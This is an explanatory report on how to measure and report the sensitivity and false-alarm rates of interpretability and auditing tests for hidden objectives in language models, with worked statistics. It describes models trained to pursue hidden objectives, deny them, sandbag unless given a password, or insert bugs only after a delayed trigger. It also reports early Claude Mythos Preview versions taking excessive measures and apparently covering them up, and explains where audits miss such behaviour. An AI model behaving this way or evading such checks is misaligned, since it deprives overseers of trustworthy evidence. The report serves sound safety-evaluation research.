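# How to Report the Detection Power of an Interpretability Test When the Ground Truth Is Only Partly Known

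## What an interpretability test detects and how its errors are counted

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies which quantities a neural network computes between input and output, and what they represent. An interpretability test uses a model's internals to decide whether a stated structure or behaviour is present, such as a hidden objective, a lie in progress, or a feature (an internal signal for a single concept, such as "this text is in French"). Most tests read activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers usually check a test on known cases, where they have established the answer independently of the test, and then use it on models where nobody knows the answer.

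If a developer examines a new model in this way before release and finds no hidden objective, anyone who relies on that result will want to know how often the test would have found one that was there. Anthropic addressed this kind of question in its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Interpretability researchers had spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation of the model. Anthropic judged it "likely, though not certain" that such work would have caught coherent misaligned goals active in a broad variety of contexts. It did not think the work likely to catch misalignment that stays inactive in the contexts the researchers studied. Anthropic did not give a detection rate. To measure one, researchers would have to run the same investigation on models known to have such goals and count how often it finds them, then run it on models without them and count the false alarms.

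The same report does give counts for two related exercises, but neither count is for the interpretability work. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it, and flagged neither of two benign ones. An automated audit of outward behaviour succeeded 7 times out of 10 at catching odd behaviours that researchers had written into a model's instructions.

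### The tools

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. Researchers collect activations from labelled examples, such as true and false statements, and fit one weight to each coordinate. The probe returns a score for each new activation, and it can test only for what the labels describe.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained without labels to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes an SAE as turning an activation $a$ into a list $f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$ and rebuilding the activation as $\hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$. The $W$ and $b$ terms are learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Training reduces the squared error $\|a - \hat{a}\|^2$ while keeping the number of active entries small.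 The entries of $f$ are called latents, and training does not assign them meanings. A person or a language model labels each latent afterwards, usually by looking at the texts on which it is active, so a verdict like "the deception feature is on" depends on the label as much as on the SAE.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples. These were questions about a model's system prompt (the standing instructions ahead of a conversation), yes/no classifications, and requests for the text just before or after a stretch of activations. To ask a question, they rescale each activation $v$ and add it to the oracle's own activation $h$ at a placeholder position, $h' = h + \|h\|\, v/\|v\|$, then write the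 question in plain English after it. In one test, the target model had been fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow dataset) to hint at a secret word without ever saying it, and the oracle had to name the word.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) set out to reduce known weaknesses of oracles. Oracles invent details and give answers too vague to check. They can also reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that, as any reader of the transcript could.

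Natural language autoencoders are a newer, related method. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes them as two networks, one that turns an activation into a written explanation and one that turns the explanation back into an activation. The explanation is checked by how well the reconstructed activation matches the original. The paper also notes that this check doesn't penalize a false statement if the activation is reconstructed just as well with it. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, evaluated the method on auditing tasks, such as deciding whether a hint had misled a model. Every score improved early in training, but further training could lower some of the auditing scores.

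Circuit discovery looks for the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a behaviour, typically by disabling or replacing the rest and checking that the behaviour remains. Attribution graphs, a related technique, trace which internal features contributed to a particular output. Anthropic tried both attribution graphs and activation oracles in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which appears in the system card it published about the model's testing.

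Researchers can also compare a model with its earlier version. Karvonen and colleagues gave their oracle the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on the same prompt, so that its answer would reflect what fine-tuning had changed.

A tool becomes a test only when someone states what counts as a detection. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator various tools and had it finish with ten predictions about a target model's hidden behaviour. A language model then judged whether any of the ten was right. Allowing only one prediction would make this a different test with different error rates, even if the tools stayed the same.

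### What the test is looking for, and in what

*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of methods for evaluating medical tests, calls the disease the target condition, the new test the index test, and the best test currently available the reference standard, against which researchers score the index test. A reference standard that makes no errors is a gold standard. These terms apply to interpretability tests with small changes. The target condition is what the test is meant to detect, and researchers define it before running the test. The reference label is the answer against which they score the test's verdict, and it may be wrong.

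Researchers can easily name one target condition and score a test on another. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned two base models on each of three datasets (risky financial advice, reckless advice about extreme sports, bad medical advice) and called the six resulting models misaligned. They had mixed in ordinary chat data, and they report that only one of the six showed misalignment outside its narrow topic. On their grading scale, which ran to 5, a 2 meant that the oracle had correctly identified the topic of the fine-tuning. The topic is worth detecting, but being trained on risky financial advice and being misaligned are different conditions, so the success rate for identifying the topic does not measure how often the oracle detects misalignment.

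The unit is whatever receives one verdict, such as a token, a transcript, a feature or a whole model. Anthropic's interpretability analyses of Claude Mythos 5, reported in June 2026, indicated that the model was aware that certain reckless actions were transgressive while it took them. That verdict applies to particular actions. Testing whether the model has a lasting disposition to take them would require a different unit.

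A method can classify transcripts accurately even if nobody has tested how well it classifies models. For example, a probe for lies that wrongly flags 1 in 100 honest transcripts will flag about ten of 1,000 transcripts from an honest model. If the rule is to call a model dishonest when any transcript is flagged, it will mislabel nearly every honest model. A stricter rule, such as requiring 30 flags, may work well, but it is a new test, and measuring its error rates requires more models, not more transcripts from the same model.

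Published percentages can leave the unit of counting unclear. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models for the secret-word game, each with its own word, and their oracle's answers were right 21 percent of the time, against 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. An oracle would score about 21 percent if it named the word one time in five for every model, or if it almost always succeeded on four models and failed on the other sixteen. The difference matters to someone testing a twenty-first model, because repeating the question could help in the first case but probably wouldn't in the second.

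*AuditBench* raises the same issue with repeated runs. On one model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone, and in 8 of 16 with an SAE added. That is a real gain, but on only one model. Across the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues found that SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target.

### Counting the errors

The rest of this report uses an invented example in which the target condition is a hidden objective and the unit is a whole model. Researchers deliberately train a hidden objective into 20 models, called planted models, and assemble 20 clean controls, which they believe have no such objective. The test flags 17 of the planted models and 1 of the controls.

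| | Hidden objective present | Hidden objective absent |
|---|---|---|
| Test flags the model | 17 (true positives) | 1 (false positive) |
| Test does not flag it | 3 (false negatives) | 19 (true negatives) |
| Total | 20 | 20 |

Sensitivity is the share of units with the target condition that the test flags, here 17/20, or 0.85. Specificity is the share of units without the condition that the test leaves unflagged, here 19/20, or 0.95. The false-alarm rate is one minus specificity, or 0.05. Each measure uses a single column of the table, so a study with only one column can give sensitivity or specificity, but not both. All 56 models in *AuditBench* have a planted behaviour, so the success rates that Sheshadri and colleagues report are evidence about sensitivity but not specificity.

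Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity at a given threshold, here 0.90. Plain accuracy is also 0.90 (36 of 40 correct) because there are as many planted models as controls. With 20 planted models and 180 controls, a test that never flags anything would be right 90 percent of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.50, the same as expected from random guessing.

The base rate is how common the target condition is among the units to be tested. In the example, half the models have a hidden objective because the researchers built the set that way, so this figure doesn't estimate how common hidden objectives are among the models a developer will examine next year. The likelihood ratio is the factor by which a test result multiplies the odds that the condition is present. For a flag, it is sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, which here is 0.85/0.05, or 17.

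Many tests produce a score first and flag whatever lies above a threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive unit scores higher than a random negative one, and it does not depend on the threshold. A value of 0.5 means chance-level ranking and 1 means perfect ranking. AUROC can differ sharply from accuracy. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle whether a model's written reasoning was sycophantic (bent towards pleasing the user). Accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing, but the AUROC was 0.83. Oracles of this type tended to answer "No" whatever the question, but the gap between the scores they gave to "Yes" and "No" still separated the cases fairly well. The accuracy was low because the cut-off was in the wrong place. It still matters to anyone who has to act on a yes-or-no answer, because they need a cut-off.

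A two-by-two table also doesn't determine the AUROC. In the example, there are 400 ways to pair a planted model with a control. The 17 flagged planted models outscore the 19 unflagged controls, so the test ranks 323 pairs correctly. The 3 missed planted models score below the one flagged control, so it ranks 3 pairs incorrectly. The ranking of the other 74 pairs depends on scores that the table omits, so the AUROC could be anything from 0.81 to 0.99.

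Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For an interpretability test, the effect is a structure inside the model, and power is the test's sensitivity to structures of a given strength. In the example, the estimated power is 0.85 for objectives about as strong as the planted ones. An objective that affects one answer in a thousand could be much harder to detect.

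A validation study has its own power, which is its chance of detecting a given property of the test, such as a sensitivity above 0.70. A test with a sensitivity of exactly 0.70 would flag 17 or more of 20 planted models about 11 percent of the time, and 18 or more about 4 percent of the time. To show that sensitivity exceeds 0.70 by the usual 5 percent standard, the study therefore needs at least 18 flagged models, one more than the 17 in the example. If the true sensitivity is 0.85, the test will flag that many only about 40 percent of the time, so the study's power is about 40 percent.

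### What "partly known" means

All of these counts require cases with known answers. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a textbook chapter, slightly overstates the difficulty of finding them when it claims that real-world data offer no ground truth for interpretability and that simulated data offer only something that resembles it. Someone who trains a behaviour into a real language model does know something about that model, but they don't have a full list of what else it contains, and often they cannot be sure that it uses the planted structure on the inputs they examine. The size of these gaps depends on the kind of known case.

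Synthetic data with chosen features leave the fewest gaps in the ground truth. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate activations without a language model. They fix 16,384 feature directions in a space of 768 dimensions, draw at random which features fire in each sample (34 on average), and add up the firing directions with random strengths. Some features tend to fire together, and some can fire only when a "parent" feature does, as "dog" requires "animal". The researchers then train an SAE on the result and score each latent as a yes/no classifier for the true feature it matches best. This fills every cell of the two-by-two table for every latent, and no SAE design they tried was perfect. Because the activations are sums of directions by construction, the benchmark cannot show whether real models store concepts that way. They therefore call it a lower-bound test, meaning that a design that fails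 on it is unlikely to work on a real model, while passing is much weaker evidence that a design will work. The data also contain no model behaviour, so they cannot show whether a test picks out the features that a model uses.

Researchers can also build a network to run a known algorithm. They write a short program, such as one that reverses a list, and translate it into the weights of a small transformer, the network design behind current language models. They then know what each component does and that the output depends on it, so these networks are well suited to testing circuit discovery methods. They can also train a small network to follow the program, but it may contain extra mechanisms that nobody designed. Either way, the network's internal structure is likely to be far tidier than that of a large language model.

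Model organisms are models deliberately trained to show an undesired or unusual behaviour. The network is real, and the researchers know what they trained it on and can check that the training worked. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each model through 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour, had a language model score the responses from 0 to 10, and counted those at 5 or above. Every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model without this training. This establishes what the model does but not the internal form of the behaviour, which might be a goal, a role the model plays or a set of separate habits. A test for hidden goals covers only the first of these.

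Apart from what was deliberately planted, a model organism's contents are largely unknown. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that their base model already had, so an investigator could find a genuine problem that nobody planted and get no credit for it. Control models can also have problems that nobody planted. In one exercise in Anthropic's February report, reviewers compared four baseline models with four models trained to be subtly misaligned. They found concerning behaviour in all four baselines too, though to a lesser degree, because of the way Anthropic had trained them. A network with random weights avoids this problem but resembles a working model much less.

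A planted behaviour can also be inactive during a test. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a model trained to put bugs into code only after it had worked across several contexts with the same external memory file. Anthropic's audit, which had caught misaligned models in all earlier exercises, missed this one. This result is for a whole audit rather than interpretability specifically, but the same difficulty applies there. If the model does not compute the planted behaviour on the inputs under study, its activations may contain no sign of it for a test to detect.

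Prompted lies are much easier to collect. Researchers instruct a model to answer falsely, check the answers against the facts, and can collect thousands of labelled transcripts in a day. They know that the model was told to lie and that its statement is false, but not whether its internal state resembles that of a model which deceives for reasons of its own, since lying on request may be closer to acting. The instruction is also in the prompt, so a tool that reconstructs the prompt from the activations can give the right answer without detecting any lie. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem in the secret-word game by training the word into the weights, so it never appeared in the input text.

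The remaining kind is the natural case, where nobody planted the condition and evidence other than the test confirms it, such as a log of the model's actions. According to Anthropic's update, early versions of the model Claude Mythos Preview sometimes took excessive measures to complete difficult tasks and in rare cases appeared to try to cover them up. A log can show that the model took the measures, but whether it tried to cover them up is partly a matter of interpretation. A researcher who wants to use such a transcript as a known case of deception has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Natural cases also enter the collection only if some other method caught them. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine, called verification bias, which can arise when a study uses only the patients whose disease status the gold standard has confirmed. With deceptive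 models the selection could be severe, because a lie that left no trace in the logs or in the model's written reasoning would never become a known case.

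## Measuring how often the test finds what is known to be there

In the invented example, the test flagged 17 of 20 planted models, so its observed sensitivity is 0.85. With a different 20 models, planted in the same way, the count might have been 15 or 19. A confidence interval shows how far the true sensitivity could plausibly be from the observed value, which could be quite far with only 20 cases. Researchers often leave the interval out. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) informally searched for psychology articles that used language models and reported their accuracy, and found that fewer than half included any measure of uncertainty.

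### An exact interval for a proportion

Suppose that the test flags each planted model with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The number of flags $X$ among $n$ models then follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(X = k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Nobody knows $p$, but some values fit the result badly. If $p$ were 0.50, a study of 20 models would produce 17 or more flags only about once in 800 tries. That probability rises with $p$ and reaches 2.5 percent at about $p = 0.62$. At about $p = 0.97$, the probability of 17 or *fewer* flags is 2.5 percent. These two values of $p$ are the limits of the 95 percent interval for 17 out of 20.

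This is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. For $x$ flags among $n$ models, its limits $p_L$ and $p_U$ solve

$$\sum_{k=x}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p_L^k (1-p_L)^{n-k} = \frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x} \binom{n}{k} p_U^k (1-p_U)^{n-k} = \frac{\alpha}{2},$$

with $\alpha = 0.05$ for a 95 percent interval. Software can get both limits from the beta distribution, using a formula that Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, include in their appendix. The lower limit is the $\alpha/2$ quantile of $\text{Beta}(x,\, n-x+1)$ and the upper limit is the $1-\alpha/2$ quantile of $\text{Beta}(x+1,\, n-x)$.

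Statisticians call the interval exact because its guarantee holds for any number of cases. The interval lies wholly above the true sensitivity only when the probability of a count at least as high as the one observed was below 2.5 percent. This happens in at most 2.5 percent of studies, and the interval lies wholly below the true sensitivity in at most another 2.5 percent, so at least 95 percent of such intervals contain the true value. The share is usually higher because counts are whole numbers, so their probabilities rarely reach exactly 2.5 percent. This makes the interval somewhat wider than it needs to be.

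The textbook interval, $\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, relies on a normal approximation. For 17 out of 20 it runs from 69 to an impossible 101 percent, and for 20 out of 20 it has zero width, which would mean that the test certainly never misses. In Anglin's simulations with fewer than 50 cases and a high true rate, 95 percent intervals of this kind sometimes contained the true value only 60 percent of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate slightly towards one half, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. Both run from about 64 to 95 percent for 17 out of 20, and either would be a reasonable choice. For a safety claim, the guarantee of the exact interval is probably worth a few points of extra width.

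### When the test finds everything or nothing

If the test flags all $n$ planted models, the upper limit is 1 and the lower limit satisfies $p_L^n = \alpha/2$, so $p_L = (\alpha/2)^{1/n}$. For 20 out of 20, this gives 83 percent. If the test flags none, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is $1 - (\alpha/2)^{1/n}$, or 17 percent for 0 out of 20. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), which is about estimating how often a model produces harmful output, calls the zero lower limit trivial. For a detection test, the upper limit is the useful one because it limits how high the detection rate could be.

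A test that never finds a known behaviour in a small number of runs may still be able to detect it. In March 2026 Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their AI investigator, using chat alone, had never identified scepticism of AI regulation in one of their models. For zero detections in 16 runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate extends up to 21 percent. In the later version of their paper, the investigator identified the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs.

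Often only a lower bound on sensitivity matters, for example to support a claim that a test catches at least 90 percent of cases. The 5 percent allowed error can then all go on one side of the confidence interval. If the test flags all $n$ cases, the claim holds with 95 percent confidence once $0.90^n$ is below 0.05, which first happens at $n = 29$. Claiming at least 95 percent sensitivity requires 59 detections without a miss, and claiming at least 99 percent requires 299.

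Aerospace engineers use the same calculation to qualify inspectors who look for cracks in metal parts without damaging the parts. ASTM's *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution* describes a typical requirement, which is to show with 95 percent confidence that the probability of finding a crack of a critical size is 90 percent. For one such demonstration, NASA requires 29 flawed specimens.

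The number of cases has to be fixed in advance. A team that misses a few planted models and keeps going until it gets 29 detections in a row has not shown 90 percent sensitivity, because even a mediocre test will eventually produce such a run. A plan can allow one miss if it includes 46 cases, or two misses if it includes 61. Allowing for misses is often sensible, because a test with a true sensitivity of 0.95 meets a 90 percent requirement but will flag 29 out of 29 only about 23 percent of the time.

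### Three blind auditing games

Nobody has published a demonstration of this size in which interpretability alone finds hidden objectives in whole language models. The closest evidence comes from auditing games, in which one team plants something in a model and another team investigates without knowing what was planted or whether anything was.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly. Reward models are networks that imitate human raters by scoring answers during training. Invented documents in the training data described 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of these errors, and it also exploited the other five. Four teams then investigated the model. Three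 had its weights and training data, and they discovered the objective after 1.5, 10 and 31 researcher-hours. The fourth could only chat with the model, and it failed after more than 70 hours.

Three successes out of four would give an interval from 19 to 99 percent, but even that assumes the teams were independent and worked under the same conditions. Two of the successful teams were originally one. After a researcher solved the game in 90 minutes, the organisers put that researcher and anyone who had seen the solution in one team and everyone else in another. The teams also had different access. Most importantly, there was only one model with a planted objective, so the sample size for estimating how many hidden objectives such an audit would catch is one. The successes also don't measure interpretability alone. One of the three successful teams never used the model's internals, and Marks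 and colleagues later found that a simple search of the training data by meaning could have replaced the SAE step that gave the fastest team its answer.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested benign models alongside models that sandbag, meaning they hide a capability during an evaluation. The red team made two sandbagging models, which performed worse unless the input contained a secret password, and three benign models, two of which had odd habits meant to mislead the blue team investigating them. In the first phase, the blue team could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. It caught one of the two sandbagging models but also flagged all three benign ones, so it classified one model out of five correctly. In the second phase, it could also train the models, and it classified two out of five correctly.

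The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers in the first phase and the other in the second. Training exposed the one the team had missed, but the team's confidence that the other was sandbagging fell from 93 to 49 percent. Sensitivity was 1 out of 2 in each phase, with an exact interval from 1 to 99 percent. Taylor and colleagues conclude that they cannot estimate detection rates from so few models and a single blue team. They also found that the probes had correctly indicated deception in the sandbagger missed in the first phase, but the team had not trusted the probes enough to rely on them, partly because they had also fired on benign models.

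*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise in which a person and an automated agent caught all three of Anthropic's deliberately trained saboteurs. Although this was an audit of behaviour, its counts illustrate how little a perfect score can establish. The agent generated about 2,100 transcripts for each audit, and the human auditor had two hours to judge five models. The auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for the three saboteurs and below 50 percent for the two benign models.

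Someone flipping a coin for each model would get all five right once in 32 tries, so luck is unlikely to explain the result. The test's accuracy is still very uncertain, because three out of three gives a lower limit of only 29 percent for sensitivity, and two out of two gives only 16 percent for specificity. The saboteur models also did not conceal their sabotage, so the result applies only to overt sabotage.

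Without the human, the agent's report and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The two procedures gave different results on two models, and the one with the human did better both times. This would happen one time in four if the procedures were equally good, so the counts alone do not establish that the human helped. The transcripts are better evidence. The agent had correctly described the sabotage in its summaries of individual conversations, but it lost this information when condensing thousands of them into one report. The human found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

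### AuditBench

*AuditBench* is the main source for larger numbers. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The behaviours include flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained four models for each behaviour, instilling it with either transcripts that demonstrate it or 40,000 synthetic documents about a fictional AI that has it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning on evasive answers or KTO, a method that also penalises confessions.

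The investigator was a smaller language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one additional tool. It investigated each model 16 times in each set-up, and a run succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. The paper gives these success rates over all 56 models:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
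| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques, not scaffolded | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated behavioural auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the first words of its answer are fixed in advance. In the scaffolded versions, a second model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time. These techniques don't require access to the target's internals, whereas steering adds a direction to the target's activations, in this case one meant to make it more honest.

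The success rate depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on models with synthetic documents and supervised anti-confession training, but in only 22.2 percent on models with transcripts and KTO. On the first group, the five tools that use model internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 percent with chat alone to 46.9 percent. They made almost no difference on transcript models with supervised anti-confession training, and they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on both groups of KTO models.

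Activation oracles and one form of steering were the best of these five, and each beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. This is a small advantage, since a tool with no effect would beat chat alone on nearly half of them by chance. But some gains on individual behaviours were much too large to be due to chance. On the model sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 14 of 16 with activation oracles.

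Sheshadri and colleagues also checked what each tool's output revealed without the investigator, and found that useful evidence often did not lead to more successful audits. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the investigator never used the tool, as in two thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion. Sometimes it pursued false leads, because models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have. It could also fail to draw the right conclusion from the evidence. On a model that cheats at programming tasks by hard-coding the expected answers, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code. A sensitivity figure from *AuditBench* therefore describes a tool together with a particular investigator, and a better investigator might get more out of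 the same SAE.

Every run ends with ten guesses, so an investigator that listed ten common chatbot faults without looking at the target would be right some of the time. Flattery and deferring to users who are wrong, for example, are both among the 14 behaviours. None of the targets was an unmodified model, so the detection rates can't be compared with a baseline. Running the investigator on unmodified Llama and checking its guesses against the same 14 behaviours would show how often such guesses match.

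The headline rates also appear to include models that the researchers used to tune the tools. They developed the tools on 12 models, which covered six behaviours and both ways of instilling them, all with supervised anti-confession training. The results for two of these behaviours are counts out of 64 runs, or 16 runs on each of four models, so the tuning models must be among them. The improvement from 40.2 to 46.9 percent was measured on a group of 14 models that includes six of the 12. Because the researchers chose settings such as the SAE filter's cut-off by their performance on those 12, some of the improvement may come from tuning. Tuning can't explain all of it, because the transcript models included the other six and showed almost no improvement.

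### Why 896 runs can count as 28

Each set-up in *AuditBench* has $56 \times 16 = 896$ runs, but runs on the same behaviour tend to turn out alike. Using only chat, the investigator identified the models that care strongly about animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, and the models that defer to users in only 17 of 64. After a few runs on one behaviour, another run adds little information about how the investigator would do on a new behaviour. The interval around the 35.5 percent for chat alone is therefore wider than the roughly 32 to 39 percent that independent runs would give.

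Survey statisticians call such groups clusters. They measure the similarity within them by the intraclass correlation $\rho$, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. With $B$ runs in each cluster, the variance of the overall rate is larger than it would be for independent runs by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho\,(B - 1), \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{DEFF}}$$

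Here $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would carry the same information. *AuditBench* has 14 clusters of 64 runs, or 896 runs in total. If we assume, for illustration, that $\rho$ is 0.5, the design effect is $1 + 0.5 \times 63 = 32.5$ and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 28. If $\rho$ were 0.1, $n_{\text{eff}}$ would be about 123.

To learn more about detection rates in general, researchers need more behaviours, since more runs on the same ones would hardly help. With $m$ clusters, $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $m/\rho$, which is 28 for 14 behaviours and a $\rho$ of 0.5. Under this assumption, one run per model would have been equivalent to about 22 independent runs, and the other fifteen runs per model added the equivalent of about six.

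Anglin recommends replacing $n$ with $n_{\text{eff}}$ in the Wilson formula, and reducing $n_{\text{eff}}$ further when there are few clusters. In simulations with as few as five clusters, the resulting intervals contained the true value about 95 percent of the time, although $\rho$ was only about 0.1. For chat alone in *AuditBench*, this method gives an interval from about 19 to 56 percent. Readers of the study usually want to know how the investigator would do on behaviours that nobody has tried yet, and this wide interval is the right one for that purpose. The narrower interval, from 32 to 39 percent, is still right for a reader who cares only about these particular models.

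The invented example would have the same problem if the 20 planted models had only five hidden objectives among them, with four slightly different models for each. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 20 models would count as 8 independent ones, and correcting for having only five clusters would reduce that to about 4. The sensitivity would still be 0.85, but the interval would run from about 37 to 98 percent.

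A very large number of data points can hide how few independent samples there are. Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology*, examined a benchmark for software that finds blur, folds and pen marks in microscope images. Researchers score the software on individual pixels, but the pixels come from only 24 slides, and four of those slides contain 70 percent of the annotated pixels. The effective sample size was 6.2. A probe tested on a million tokens from a handful of models would have a similar problem.

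### How many cases a study needs

The number of planted cases needed to estimate a single sensitivity depends on how narrow the interval should be. For a true rate of 0.85, Anglin's table gives 51 cases for an interval of plus or minus 10 percentage points and 199 for plus or minus 5. Clean controls do not count towards these numbers.

Comparing two tools takes more. If the true success rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and different cases go to each tool, the number of independent runs needed for each is approximately

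$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The $z$ terms are quantiles of the normal distribution, 1.96 for a 5 percent significance level and 0.84 for 80 percent power. The difference between the tools is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. Telling 40.2 percent from 46.9 percent takes $7.85 \times 0.489 / 0.0045$, or about 860, independent runs with each tool. Sheshadri and colleagues had 224 runs with chat alone on that group of models, 16 for each behaviour, which are equivalent to about 26 independent runs if $\rho = 0.5$.

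The comparison is somewhat stronger than this suggests, because the investigator used every tool on the same models. Some behaviours are hard to find with any tool, and subtracting one tool's success rate from another's for each behaviour removes this shared difficulty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend paired comparisons for this reason. With 14 behaviours, a paired comparison has 80 percent power to detect an average improvement of 6.7 points only if the standard deviation of the improvement across behaviours is below about 8 or 9 points. The variation can be far larger for single tools, since activation oracles improved the result for one behaviour by 81 points. Averaging over five tools removes some of this variation, but it seems doubtful that 14 behaviours are enough to establish a 6.7-point improvement.

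### Sensitivity depends on how strong the planted structure is

So far the calculations have treated sensitivity as one number, but in crack inspection it varies with crack size, because large cracks are easier to find than small ones. AFGROW's *POD Analysis*, part of a handbook on damage tolerance, describes two ways to measure how well an inspection detects cracks. Engineers can demonstrate a detection rate at one crack size, as in the 29-specimen test, or fit a curve that gives the probability of detection at every size. Astronomers similarly add artificial signals to real telescope data, such as the dip in a star's brightness that a passing planet would cause, and count how many their software recovers at each signal strength.

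For an interpretability test, the horizontal axis would be the strength of the planted structure. This could be the share of answers that the behaviour affects, or the share of training examples that demonstrate it. (For an SAE tested on synthetic data, it could be how often the true feature fires.) Each planted model gives one point, detected or missed, and a common choice for the curve is logistic:

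$$\log \frac{P(s)}{1 - P(s)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log_{10} s$$

Here $P(s)$ is the sensitivity at strength $s$, and $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ are fitted to the data. Suppose that in the invented example the test detects 90 percent of hidden objectives that affect one answer in ten, and 50 percent of those that affect one in a hundred. The curve then predicts that it detects 10 percent of those that affect one in a thousand. The sensitivity of 0.85 corresponds to objectives that affect about six answers in a hundred, which a reader can't tell from the 0.85 alone.

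Engineers often summarise the curve by the size at which it reaches 90 percent, called $a_{90}$. Because they estimate this from a limited sample, they also give $a_{90/95}$, a larger size that allows for the uncertainty with 95 percent confidence. ASTM has a standard practice, E2862, for calculating both from hit-or-miss data. An interpretability paper could likewise report the weakest behaviour that its test detects at least 90 percent of the time. A rule of thumb in inspection is to use at least 60 targets to fit such a curve, which is about the number of models in *AuditBench*.

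Researchers could make those 60 with little compute by training one model and scaling the change in its weights up and down, but all 60 would be versions of a single planted case, so the clustering problem would be extreme. The logistic formula can also mislead, because it always approaches 100 percent as strength increases, while a real test may miss one kind of objective however strong that objective is. Plotting the raw share of detections in each range of strengths would reveal this.

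Choosing a measure of strength is harder for behaviours than for cracks. Sheshadri and colleagues measured how often each planted behaviour appeared in scenarios written to bring it out, but how often it appears in ordinary conversation seems to matter more for detection. Flattery appears in most conversations, and the investigator found it reliably by chatting. Giving only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers can be just as strong a behaviour when triggered, but the investigator rarely found it by chatting, and none of the tools that use the model's internals helped. A curve for such behaviours needs at least two axes, one for the behaviour's strength when triggered and one for how often the trigger occurs.

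Even a well-measured detection curve is specific to the conditions in which it was measured. Harding and Hugo's *Guidelines for Interpretation of Published Data on Probability of Detection* identifies four key issues that engineers need to address before applying a published curve to a new inspection, even for cracks in metal, where everyone agrees on what size means.

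## Measuring false alarms with clean models and random networks

A test that flags every model has a sensitivity of 100 percent but is useless, because its result does not depend on what the model contains. Planted models alone cannot reveal this fault, so researchers also need negatives, which are cases without the target condition.

Open-ended audits are especially prone to this problem. The AI investigator that Sheshadri and colleagues used always finished with ten guesses, so it would have made ten guesses about a clean model too. To measure its false-alarm rate, it must be allowed to report that it found nothing.

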